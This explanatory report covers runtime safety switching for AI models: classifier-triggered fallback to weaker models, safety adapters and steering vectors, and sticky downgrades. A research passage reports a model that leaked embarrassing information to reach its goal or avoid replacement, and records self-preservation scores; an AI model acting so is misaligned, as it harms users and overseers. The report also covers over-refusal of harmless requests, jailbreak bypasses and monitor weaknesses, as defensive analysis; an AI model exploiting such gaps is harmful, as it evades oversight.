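# Switching Model Variants at Runtime as a Safety Measure, and How It Fails

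## What it means to switch model variants at runtime

Switching model variants at runtime means changing which version of an AI model answers a single request. Companies do this for several reasons, including safety. When an automated check flags a request as risky, the system passes only that request to a weaker or more restricted version. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with switches of this kind in June 2026. Such a switch is a setting in a running service, and like other software settings it can go wrong because someone chooses the wrong value or because a value stays in force after the reason for it has gone.

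### One request, from trigger to log entry

A security engineer might ask Claude Fable 5.1, the September 2026 successor to Fable 5, to look for vulnerabilities in an old compiled program whose source code is lost. The engineer owns the program and wants to repair it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company still blocks this kind of search for general users because it is more commonly an attacker's technique.

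The system checks requests in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity. The probe is a small detector that works on the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then examines the escalated traffic, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the request. A trigger is a classifier or rule that sends a request to another variant.

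Fable 5.1 now gives no answer. On most interfaces, the system runs the same request on Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the engineer reads Opus 4.8's reply in the same conversation. Re-running a flagged request on a different, usually weaker, model is called fallback.

Developers who use the models through Anthropic's programming interface (API) can see a record of the switch. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response names the model that answered. A marker in the content shows where one model took over from the other and which policy area caused the switch, here "cyber". A usage list has one entry per attempt. In Anthropic's sample, Fable 5 appears with 535 input tokens and no output, followed by Opus 4.8 with 412 input tokens and 264 output tokens. A serving record is a log entry that identifies which variant produced an output and why. The reason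 can be missing, because some refusals match no named policy area and leave the category field empty.

### Four ways to switch

A variant is a complete configuration that can answer a request. It consists of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and any adapter, steering vector, added prompt text and safeguards. Two services that run identical weights are therefore different variants if one has an extra paragraph of instructions or a stricter classifier. Providers have four main ways to move a request from one variant to another.

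An adapter is a small matrix update that engineers train separately and add to a model's frozen weights. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Because adapters are small, a provider can keep one copy of the large model in memory and attach, remove or scale an adapter for each request.

A steering vector is a direction that the system adds to the model's activations while the model runs, to shift its behaviour, for instance toward caution. The weights don't change. The steering strength, written α, sets how strongly the vector shifts behaviour. α also denotes the scaling of an adapter.

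Prompt modification is simpler still. The provider adds or rewrites text that the model processes before it answers. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 reports that, in tests, the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors had. Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt (the standing instructions) on claude.ai, and left the change in training for future releases. A developer who uses the same weights through the API, without that prompt, gets a variant without the fix.

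Fallback is the bluntest method because it switches the user to a different model, with its own weights, training and behavior. It cannot be applied partially, whereas α adjusts the strength of an adapter or steering vector.

### Training, filters and cost routing

Safety training changes a model's weights. Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) lists this training as a separate layer of defence from the classifiers. The effects of training are present wherever the weights are used, and changing them takes more training. This is why Anthropic could measure misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and infer a similar level in Fable 5, as it did in its launch post for Fable 5. The same inference doesn't work for a runtime switch, because the switch may be on in one product and off in another.

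A filter that only blocks ends the exchange with a refusal, but the same classifier can be set to trigger a switch to another model instead. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request falls back to another model automatically. The API by default blocks the request and gives a reason, and the developer has to opt in to anything further. Even then, a request that tries to extract the model's private reasoning is still refused under the default routing, because it has no recommended fallback model.

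Providers also use similar machinery to save money. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT chose for each job between cheap, fast models and slower ones that reasoned better. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, described users who had thought GPT-5 was a single model and resented the lack of control. OpenAI fixed faults in the routing and brought back an older model for paying customers. A cost router wastes the user's time if it picks too weak a model, or the provider's money if it picks one that is too strong. A safety switch withholds capability on purpose, and its worst error is to let a dangerous request reach the strong model. Anthropic keeps the two separate in its API, where only a classifier's decision triggers a fallback. If Fable 5 is overloaded, the customer gets an error.

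The users' complaint carries over to safety switching all the same. They had asked one model and could not tell which one had answered.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of one new model with the same weights. Fable 5 went to the general public with new classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation, which means harvesting a model's answers to train a competitor. Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic kept the pairing for version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November. By the November release, organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedicine could apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

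The public and the vetted defenders use the same weights but get different systems. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 when the classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they do.

The names Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do not always identify a single variant. At launch, Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers the same weights with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. It called this arrangement Fable 5 in one passage of the launch post and Mythos 5 in another. To know which variant a customer was using, one needs the list of safeguards in force.

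### Why switch instead of refusing

Anthropic's main argument is that the user still gets an answer from a capable model, Opus 4.8, which the company considers a far better experience than an outright refusal. This makes false alarms less harmful. A student whose homework question is wrongly flagged gets a somewhat weaker answer rather than none, so the provider can flag much more.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

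There is also a safety argument for fallback, which is that a flagged request can get no more help than the fallback model can give, and that model is already on the market. Anthropic found that the classifiers fired consistently in its cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8, and it concluded that the release gave attackers no new cyber capabilities. This argument holds only when the trigger fires, and fallback does not restrict what the weaker model can do by itself. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that sends such requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own testing had already shown that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, so switching models withheld little in this case.

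The remaining reason is that switching affects only part of the traffic. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. That average includes people who might never have seen a fallback, such as someone using Fable 5 for history essays, and biologists, who would have seen one almost every time. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered a switch to Opus 4.8 "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic's later figures support this. In its tests, the biology classifier it retrained in August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent, so most of the earlier ones had been on requests the company was willing to let Fable 5 answer.

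Hard technical work may also set off the triggers more often than ordinary use does. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it answered itself, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported. The pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0 percent overall. If the overall figure is a plain average, roughly 15 percent of the tasks went to Opus 4.8, about three times the ceiling Anthropic gave for sessions in general. (The diverted tasks may have been harder to begin with, so the gap between the first two figures is not a clean measure of what the switch cost.)

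The switch affects flagged traffic, which is not always risky. Anthropic notes on a support page that the checks cover everything the model takes in, including files, stored memory and web search results. A document that the user merely attached can therefore trigger a fallback.

### Why this is a configuration problem

Between June and August 2026, the behaviour of Fable 5 changed at least three times without a new model release. Two days after launch, Anthropic replaced the first version of its safeguard against frontier AI development with one that sends flagged requests to an Opus model. On July 1, the model returned from a suspension under US export controls with the new cyber classifier, which blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The retrained biology classifier followed on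 August 7, and by then flagged biology requests went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

A developer who sent the same questions to "claude-fable-5" all summer could have received different answers each month under the same model name. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recalls that many users thought the model had become less intelligent in July, until an outside tester found that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. This is one blogger's account, but it fits what Anthropic disclosed about the July classifier.

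Reviewers of a new model mainly ask what its weights can do. When the model can be switched at runtime, they also have to ask who set the switch, whom it applies to, how long it lasts and what testing came first. For Fable 5, the answers vary from setting to setting. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* had developers name the fallback model. They can now let Anthropic choose, and Anthropic may change its recommendation without any change to the developer's code. App users get fallback automatically, while API customers have to request it. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API may keep sending it to the weaker model for about an hour. Anthropic reported how reliably the July classifier stops the Amazon technique but did not quantify the extra false alarms.

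In software engineering, a feature flag is a setting that turns a code path on or off in a running system without a new release. The API's "fallbacks" parameter works like one. Without the parameter, a flagged request ends in a refusal, but including it usually gets an answer from another model.

A misconfiguration is a wrong setting, rather than a bug in the code, that makes a system behave incorrectly. For example, if an operator allows the fallback model too few requests per minute, the system will refuse flagged requests at busy times even though the code works as intended.

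A canary release sends a change to a small share of traffic first, so engineers can compare results before expanding the rollout. A provider with a new classifier might apply it to one request in a hundred and count how many harmless coding questions fall back, before applying it to the rest.

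## Adapters and steering vectors as safety controls

Unlike fallback, adapters and steering vectors let a provider make the same model more cautious by varying amounts. Several research groups have built such safety controls since 2025. The better ones make small models harder to misuse, but they also make the models worse at some ordinary tasks, especially coding. Steering can also change other behaviour unintentionally.

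### The formulas

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are grids of numbers that multiply the activations at each layer. Let W be one such matrix. An adapter leaves W as it is and adds a correction:

W + αBA

B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 2,560 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have 2,560 rows and 4 columns, and A 4 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W. The dimension they share, here 4, is the rank. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) used these sizes in a 4-billion-parameter model. W holds about 10.5 million numbers, and its adapter holds 26,624. α multiplies BA, so setting α = 0 restores the original model.

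Suppose W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the incoming activations are x = (1, 3). Without the adapter, the layer outputs Wx = (2, 3). Let A be the single row (0.5, 0.5) and B the single column (1, −1). Then Ax = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and multiplying B by 2 gives the correction (2, −2). At α = 1 the output is (4, 1). At α = 0.5 it is (3, 2), halfway between the original output and the output at α = 1. For the input (1, −1), Ax is 0, so the adapter changes nothing at any α.

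For a steering vector, the sum is simpler:

h + αv

h is the list of activations at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word), and v is a fixed list of the same length. Engineers often find v by running two sets of prompts, averaging the activations over each set and subtracting. If the average is (2, 4) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones, then v = (1, 3), a crude "refusal direction". With h = (3, 1) and α = 0.5, the steered activations are (3.5, 2.5). The push is (0.5, 1.5) for every token, whether the conversation is about nerve agents or a birthday cake.

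The gated form lets the size of the push depend on the activations:

h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · v

w is a list of weights and b a single number, both set by training. The dot in w·h means that one multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. ReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Take w = (1, −1) and b = −1, with v and α as before. For h = (3, 1), the sum in brackets is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and the push is the same as in the ungated example. For h = (1, 2) the sum is −2, ReLU makes it 0, and the activations stay as they are. For h = (5, 1) the sum is 3, so the push is three times as large and the result is (6.5, 5.5).

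### Constitutional adapters

The most direct test of such controls as a runtime safety measure is Lowet and Kurzeja's work from September 2026. They first trained adapters and vectors on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with things it would normally refuse. The model refused in some examples and complied in others. The resulting controls did poorly against jailbreaks outside the training data, so the researchers removed all harmful requests from that data.

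The researchers instead used two synthetic corpora written by Claude Opus 5, each with about 18,000 documents and 45 million tokens. The first drew on Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have. Most of its documents are stories in which an AI character behaves as the constitution describes, and the rest show an assistant advising a user who faces a dilemma. The second corpus, a control, drew on an invented handbook of careful work, with section titles such as "Mistakes and spoiled work". It covered cooking, gardening, home repair and similar subjects, but not ethics. The researchers also limited the stock phrases specific to each corpus so that the two would differ more in content than in style.

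They then trained one adapter on each corpus and subtracted:

ΔW = B_C A_C − B_K A_K

C stands for the constitution and K for the control. The difference is an adapter with twice the rank, and the model runs with W + αΔW. Gated vectors need a different procedure because the ReLU makes subtracting their parameters meaningless. For these, the system computes both pushes from the same activations and adds only their difference.

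The subtraction is meant to remove a side effect of training on any synthetic corpus, which pulls a model toward the format and tone of the documents. Both adapters contain that pull, so subtracting one from the other should leave mainly the constitution's content. The control adapters showed that the pull matters. An adapter trained on household advice raised the success rate of one family of jailbreak templates from 56 percent to more than 90 percent.

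This result suggests that the control adapter may encode the opposite of refusing, so that subtracting it just adds refusals indirectly. Lowet and Kurzeja tested this explanation by running the control with α = −1. The model should have become safer if the explanation were right, but its defences got weaker again. The control's gated vectors were also almost at right angles to the refusal direction.

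### Gains against attacks

The main experiments used Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, with three training runs per method. Three other models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern, with somewhat smaller and more variable effects. Where the developer had published a base model, the researchers trained the adapter on the base model and then attached it, unchanged, to the finished chat model.

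The largest gains came against multi-turn attacks, in which an attacker model works toward a harmful goal over a long conversation. Adapters and gated vectors trained on the constitution alone raised the share of attacks the target model withstood by about 15 percentage points. The subtracted versions raised it by about 30 points. Ordinary refusal steering raised it by about 8 points, and a safety instruction in the system prompt added about 4.

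The two multi-turn attacks succeeded against the undefended model 99 and 95 percent of the time, so even with an average gain of 30 points from the subtracted controls, about two attacks in three still succeeded. The gains also varied widely. Against the first attack, the subtracted gated vector gained 3.5 points in one training run and 28.2 in another that differed only in its random seed.

On short single prompts, the written safety instruction did about as well as the adapters, but it weakened at long context. Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the instruction and the attack. As the filler grew, the instruction protected less and less, until the model did worse with it than without it. The adapters and vectors remained effective, probably because a model pays less attention to an instruction the further back it is, while an adapter acts on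 every token. The test used a single family of attack templates, but the finding matters for runtime switching because the sessions a provider worries about are often long.

A trained prompt might be a better alternative to adapters and steering vectors than a handwritten one. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with soft prompts, which are learned vectors that the system places before the user's text. Soft prompts gave the best balance of safety and usefulness on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, meant for phones. The safety tests used individual prompts, so it is unclear whether a soft prompt's effect would also fade over a long conversation.

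Lowet and Kurzeja also looked at misconduct by the model itself. In a simulated office, the model handled email and could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid replacement. The undefended model leaked information in 39 percent of runs, and the subtracted controls reduced that rate to close to zero. In a separate audit by AI judges, the controls trained on the constitution alone made the model score one to two points worse on self-preservation, on a ten-point scale. This side effect almost disappeared with the subtracted controls.

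### Costs in refusals, coding and tools

At α = 1, the strength used in training, the subtracted controls raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points, about as much as refusal steering did. Knowledge and mathematics scores fell only slightly, but coding scores fell much more. The undefended model passed 45.8 percent of the programming tasks, compared with about 25 percent with the subtracted LoRA adapter. The subtracted gated vector lowered the pass rate less, by 6 to 10 points. Tool calling, where the model must pick the right software function and fill in its inputs, fell from 78.3 percent by 7 to 18 points, depending on the method and the run.

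Lowet and Kurzeja describe these drawbacks as moderate. That may be fair for a chatbot, but a coding agent that loses nearly half of its successful solutions is much less useful.

The same α can also have different effects in different training runs of the subtracted LoRA adapter. Of three runs, the one that defended best against multi-turn attacks raised wrongful refusals by 34.6 points on XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming wording. Another run raised them by only 7.1 points, though both used α = 1. A provider that retrains its adapter and keeps the old α may therefore get a noticeably stricter or looser model.

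### Raising α for a flagged session

Lowet and Kurzeja propose that a monitor watch each session or user and raise α when it detects persistent jailbreak attempts. Suppose an account has tried six versions of the same forbidden request. Under fallback, the provider would send flagged messages to a weaker model. With a constitutional adapter, the provider could raise α from 0.5 to 1 and continue the conversation with the same model, which would be harder to manipulate but also more likely to refuse an innocent question.

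The evidence for this comes from tests at four strengths (α) from 0.5 to 1.25. As α increased, defence improved and compliance with harmless requests fell, both fairly smoothly. On multi-turn attacks, the subtracted LoRA adapter gave a better trade-off between the two than refusal steering at every strength tested, while the gated vector defended better only at α = 1 and above.

The proposal was not tested in a live deployment. The experiments compared fixed values of α, without a monitor that raised it partway through a conversation. They therefore do not show how often a monitor would flag innocent people, or when α should be lowered again. Changing α mid-session also leaves in place cached results computed from earlier text at the old setting. The researchers did not test attacks by people who could inspect the adapter and optimise against it.

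Such a monitor also reacts late. Multi-turn attacks start with harmless topics, so the early turns would run at low α, and the extra protection would begin only once the attack became visible.

### Setting the strength for each prompt

*CLEAR* (August 2026) describes a system that sets the strength of a safety adapter before the model writes anything. The layer computes W + g(x)ΔW, where ΔW is the adapter and g(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt x. A small network, the gate, computes g(x) from the model's own activations. The gate has about 664,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that does a similar classification task. The system first runs the prompt with the adapter off to get the gate's score, then uses that score for the whole answer.

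The training data contained about 260,000 prompts, roughly half of them harmful. Some harmless prompts looked like attacks, and some attacks looked harmless. Training gave these cases extra weight. The adapter itself was trained only on harmful prompts paired with safe replies.

The older Disentangled Safety Adapters, from Apple, mix two sets of predictions instead of two sets of weights. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, attached a small side network that reads the main model's activations without changing them. Each network gives every possible next token a score, and the system combines the two sets of scores:

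λ × (base model's scores) + (1 − λ) × (adapter's scores)

Suppose the base model gives "Sure" a 3 and "Sorry" a 1, while the adapter gives them 0 and 4. At λ = 0.5 the totals are 1.5 and 2.5, so "Sorry" scores higher. At λ = 0.8 they are 2.4 and 1.6, so "Sure" scores higher. Raising λ weakens the adapter's influence, whereas raising α strengthens it. An engineer used to α who set λ to 1, expecting full protection, would turn the safety adapter off.

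In what Krishna and colleagues call targeted alignment, a classifier keeps λ at 1 for prompts it labels safe and lowers it to a chosen value, such as 0, for the rest. The table compares both selective systems with a conventional LoRA adapter that is always on.

| Study and model | Measure | No adapter | LoRA always on | Selective adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CLEAR*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Successful attacks (HarmBench) | 32.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
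| | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | 2.8% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.1% | 66.7% | 73.5% |
| Krishna and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | Harmful helpfulness (StrongREJECT, lower is safer) | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | Safe responses (JailbreakBench) | 15% | 66% | 74% |
| | Chat quality (MT-Bench) | 7.07 | 6.37 | 6.89 |

In both studies, the selective adapter kept nearly all of the safety gain and restored much of the lost ability. Without the classifier, the best compromise setting for the same Apple adapter cut the StrongREJECT score by 45 percent and kept 91 percent of chat quality. With the classifier, the adapter could run at full strength on flagged prompts, which cut the score by 93 percent and kept 98 percent of chat quality.

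Ordinary maths and chat questions rarely look dangerous, so the adapter is mostly off or weak while the model answers them. A good score on these questions therefore shows that the classifier seldom raised a false alarm, but it is little evidence of how well the model works with the adapter on. As with the biologists who used Fable 5, the people harmed are those whose normal work resembles misuse.

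The gated adapter in *CLEAR* was also sometimes worse than the always-on adapter. On Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, it refused 9.6 percent of harmless prompts, against 4.4 percent for the always-on adapter. On the Llama model, it did slightly worse in a test of general knowledge.

Both designs are vulnerable to errors in whatever sets the strength. If a harmful prompt gets a low score, the model answers it with little or no protection, whereas an always-on adapter would still apply. The tests in *CLEAR* covered only single prompts. A gate that scores one message at a time could well miss the slow escalation that Lowet and Kurzeja used in their hardest tests.

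Zephyr-7B had no explicit safety training, so Apple's adapter could improve its safety more than it could in most commercial models. One early Apple adapter got a low StrongREJECT score partly because its answers were poorly written, and a useless answer to a harmful request counts as safe on StrongREJECT.

### Steering only when needed

A fixed steering vector affects every input, so developers have also looked for ways to apply steering selectively. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reviews four such methods for safety. CAST adds the refusal vector only if the pattern of activations meets a condition. SafeSwitch uses a probe for the same purpose. AdaSteer varies the steering strength according to the input's position along a harmfulness direction and a rejection direction. AlphaSteer's training constrains the steering to be near zero on harmless inputs, so it needs no separate yes-or-no test.

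Two other methods are more general. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) separates when to steer from how to steer, so one mechanism can set the strength for many existing kinds of vector. *GAPS* (Haider, 2026) decides neuron by neuron whether to steer. A neuron here is one entry in the list h. The method changes a neuron only if it carries reliable information about the unwanted concept and its current value looks more typical of that concept than of the desired one.

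Each refinement reduces needless interference but adds settings to choose and test. A plain steering vector needs a layer and a strength, while a conditional one also needs a detector and usually a threshold.

### Unintended effects

There is fairly strong evidence that steering disturbs other behaviour in small models. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) applied five steering methods to three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and measured the effects across nine areas of safety. Every method changed areas it was not aimed at. Social behaviours, such as flattery and needlessly prolonging a conversation, were the most fragile and worsened by up to 76 percent. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' political leanings 25 percent to the right in one case and 28 percent to the left in another. For refusal, the study tested only vectors that remove it, because adding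 the refusal vector tends to make a model refuse everything. The results therefore don't directly measure the side effects of a vector meant to make a model more cautious.

Some steering vectors weaken safety even though they are meant for something unrelated. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) examines steering that developers use to make a model more helpful on harmless requests or to make it answer in JSON, a standard data format. Both kinds worked as intended but also made the models easier to jailbreak. Attackers did not need access to the steering vector.

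*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely cause. In tests of vectors for a range of traits on six models, some vectors made jailbreaks succeed more often and others less often. The name of the trait was a poor guide to the effect. In all but the smallest model, the angle between the vector and the refusal direction was a better guide, because vectors that pointed partly against that direction weakened refusals and vectors that pointed partly along it strengthened them. Removing the part of a vector that overlapped with the refusal direction reduced its effect on jailbreaks.

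A provider's settings can therefore interact. One team might add a vector for tidy output while another relies on the model's trained refusals, and each might test its own feature and find nothing wrong. The household-advice adapter that weakened Qwen's defences is a similar case, except that an adapter changes the model's weights rather than its activations.

Capability losses are just as hard to rule out in advance. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) looked for the strongest useful steering in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that kept accuracy losses on three standard benchmarks within a set limit. Raj then tested the same settings on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5 percent of the active settings still shifted the behaviour and stayed within the limit. This rose to 72.7 percent with a limit of 3 points, and barely improved with a limit of 5. Even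 settings that passed could damage abilities outside the three benchmarks.

Raj also points out that the same α can have different effects in different layers and models, because their activations differ in size. The push (0.5, 1.5) from the earlier example is large when h is (3, 1), but it would hardly matter if h were (300, 100). A provider that keeps its old steering settings after replacing its model therefore has to measure their effect again.

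### From small models to frontier systems

None of the safety adapters that change a model's answers ran on a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, and research on how steering changes with model size has produced conflicting results.

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that steering affected refusals less as the models grew, perhaps because a larger model's additional computation outweighs the steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that in the Pythia family, the number of concepts that responded to steering instead rose from 5 of 23 in the smallest model to 9 of 23 in the largest, with a plateau above 2.8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues, whose largest model had 32 billion parameters, saw bigger unintended changes in the larger Qwen models. The three studies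 measured different things and may all be right. But it would be bad for safety if intended effects shrank with model size while side effects grew.

Gates may work better on larger models. *CLEAR* reports how well its gate separates harmful from harmless prompts, using a standard measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result rose from 0.78 on a model with half a billion parameters to 0.96 on one with 7 billion. Even on the larger model, the gate's average score was only 0.24 higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it acted more by adjusting the control's strength than by turning it on or off.

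Lowet and Kurzeja suspect that their adapters would add less to a frontier model whose main training already includes constitutional material, as Claude's does. The 30-point gain came on a model that failed against nearly every multi-turn attack, and a better-defended model has less room to improve. The losses might also be smaller, but nobody can tell from a model with 4 billion parameters.

The small-model work shows that a tiny correction can change behaviour broadly. The subtracted LoRA adapter has about 426,000 parameters, roughly one for every 10,000 in the model, and it helped against attacks that were not in its training data. Steering can also run at frontier scale, since Anthropic has used it in a live product. A provider at that scale would have to measure how much a given α improves safety and reduces coding ability in its own model, and repeat the measurements whenever it retrains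 the adapter.

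## How long a switch lasts: sticky downgrades

A single request can trigger a switch that applies to one message, the rest of a conversation, or every request from an account. The range of requests affected is called the switch scope. A sticky downgrade is a switch to a weaker or more restricted variant that stays in force after the request that caused it.

Scope matters most when the trigger was wrong. A per-message switch gives a wrongly flagged user one weaker answer. A conversation-wide switch can affect an afternoon's work, and an account-wide switch can affect projects unrelated to the flagged request.

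### ChatGPT: one message at a time

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT. When a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, it could send a message to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle those topics with extra care. After subscribers complained, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that routing worked message by message, that a switch away from the default model was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

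Under these rules, someone who wrote about a death in the family and then asked for a recipe should have had their usual model back for the recipe. Some users reported that this didn't happen. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber described long chats in which ChatGPT switched to a restricted GPT-5 and stayed there, regardless of which model they picked or what they talked about. OpenAI's support staff attributed this to the safety router, but the subscriber suspected a bug.

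Both accounts could be true. If the router considers the earlier conversation when it assesses a new message, one sensitive passage could trigger a switch on every message after it. Each switch would last for one message, but to the user it would look like a lock. A single forum post isn't enough to establish what happened. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn the router off and that it wasn't very clear when a switch took place.

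### Claude apps: the rest of the conversation

Anthropic made the switch last longer in its apps. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that after a fallback, the model picker stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. The app shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The user can select Fable 5 again at any time, but the flagged request is still in the conversation and may trigger another fallback, so Anthropic suggests editing that message first.

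The downgrade therefore lasts until the user switches back. A researcher who asks one question about toxicology and then spends two hours on a grant budget gets Opus the whole time, unless they remember to switch back in the model picker.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out the same rule for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A biology flag on Fable 5 moves the conversation to Opus 5, whose own cyber classifiers fall back to Opus 4.8, so two unrelated false alarms can move a user down two models. Anthropic describes no automatic way back up.

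### Codex: from one request to a whole account

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had the widest scope of the three. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor much like the one for Fable 5.1, with a reasoning model as the second stage. OpenAI used the monitor's results to route some high-risk traffic to less capable models. It also tracked each account's risk over time with a strike system.

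Vaughan's blog post *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* summarised the rules in OpenAI's developer documentation. OpenAI rerouted a flagged request to GPT-5.2, an older model. After repeated flags, it could reroute every request from the account until it lifted the restriction or the user qualified for Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted security professionals. A developer working on a page layout could therefore get the weaker model because the monitor had flagged requests in another project.

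Verification did not always stop the rerouting. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying customer posted a log from February 12 in which GPT-5.2 answered in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. The customer later added that the rerouting had returned even though OpenAI had verified them.

OpenAI called account-level enforcement "a relatively coarse-grained tool". On a test set of deliberately hard cases, 37 percent of the reasoning model's flags on user prompts were correct, as were 24 percent of its flags on responses. Precision could differ on ordinary traffic, but OpenAI says it accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous requests. Flagged sessions got further automated analysis, and some high-risk cases went to human reviewers. A strike system that starts from such flags still needs a good way to discard the wrong ones.

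By June 2026, OpenAI had replaced the automatic switch with a delay for the new GPT-5.6 models, in the cases its help article covered. OpenAI told users that a flagged request would wait for an additional check, and that they could instead choose to retry it on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. A high volume of risky-looking requests could still trigger the extra checks on every request from an account, whatever its subject, and activity in Codex could affect ChatGPT once GPT-5.6 became available there. The period of extra checks had no fixed length because new flagged activity could extend it.

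By the end of July, OpenAI's revised article, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer mentioned account-wide checks or the retry option. The edit does not show that the practice had stopped. Earlier in July, *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) still described reroutes from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.2.

OpenAI's API has a harsher rule. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company can temporarily revoke access to its most cyber-capable models, and requests to them then return an error. If a customer's software attaches a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI can restrict a single user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, one user's requests can cause the whole organisation to lose access. The restriction lasts seven days unless OpenAI's support staff lift it sooner.

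### Sticky routing in the Claude API

Anthropic's API has its own rule for conversations that have fallen back, which it calls sticky routing. The rule relies on a hash, a short code that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody can practically work back from the code to the text. Suppose a developer's program sends a long conversation to Fable 5, with the "fallbacks" parameter set:

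1. The classifier flags the request, and Opus 4.8 answers it.
2. The API computes a hash of the conversation's prefix, meaning its opening part, and stores the hash with the name of the model that answered. It does not store the messages.
3. The program sends the next turn. It sends the whole conversation again, with the new message at the end, and the API recognises the prefix by its hash.
4. If this request also includes "fallbacks", the API passes it directly to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 doesn't run, so nobody finds out whether it would have answered.
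5. After about an hour the stored decision lapses, and Fable 5 gets the next turn.

Anthropic doesn't say whether each new turn restarts the hour. The stored decision applies only within the customer's organisation, so another company that sends the same text is unaffected. Within the organisation, the match depends on the text, so if a program splits a flagged conversation into parallel branches, all of them would presumably go to Opus 4.8. A program that shortens or rewrites the early messages changes the hash, so it should get Fable 5 again.

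Sticky routing is only "best-effort", so the API may try Fable 5 again at any time, and the developer's code has to handle that. An attacker can also leave out the "fallbacks" parameter and send the request to Fable 5 again. Sticky routing therefore avoids futile attempts but can't block access to Fable 5, and the classifier is still needed to stop harmful requests.

Anthropic has widened the rule since launch. In June 2026, sticky routing applied only to non-streaming requests, where the whole reply arrives at once. By November, it also applied to streaming requests, where the reply arrives piece by piece. Without changing any code, a developer with a streaming product could have gone from having every turn tried first on Fable 5 to staying on Opus 4.8 for an hour after a switch.

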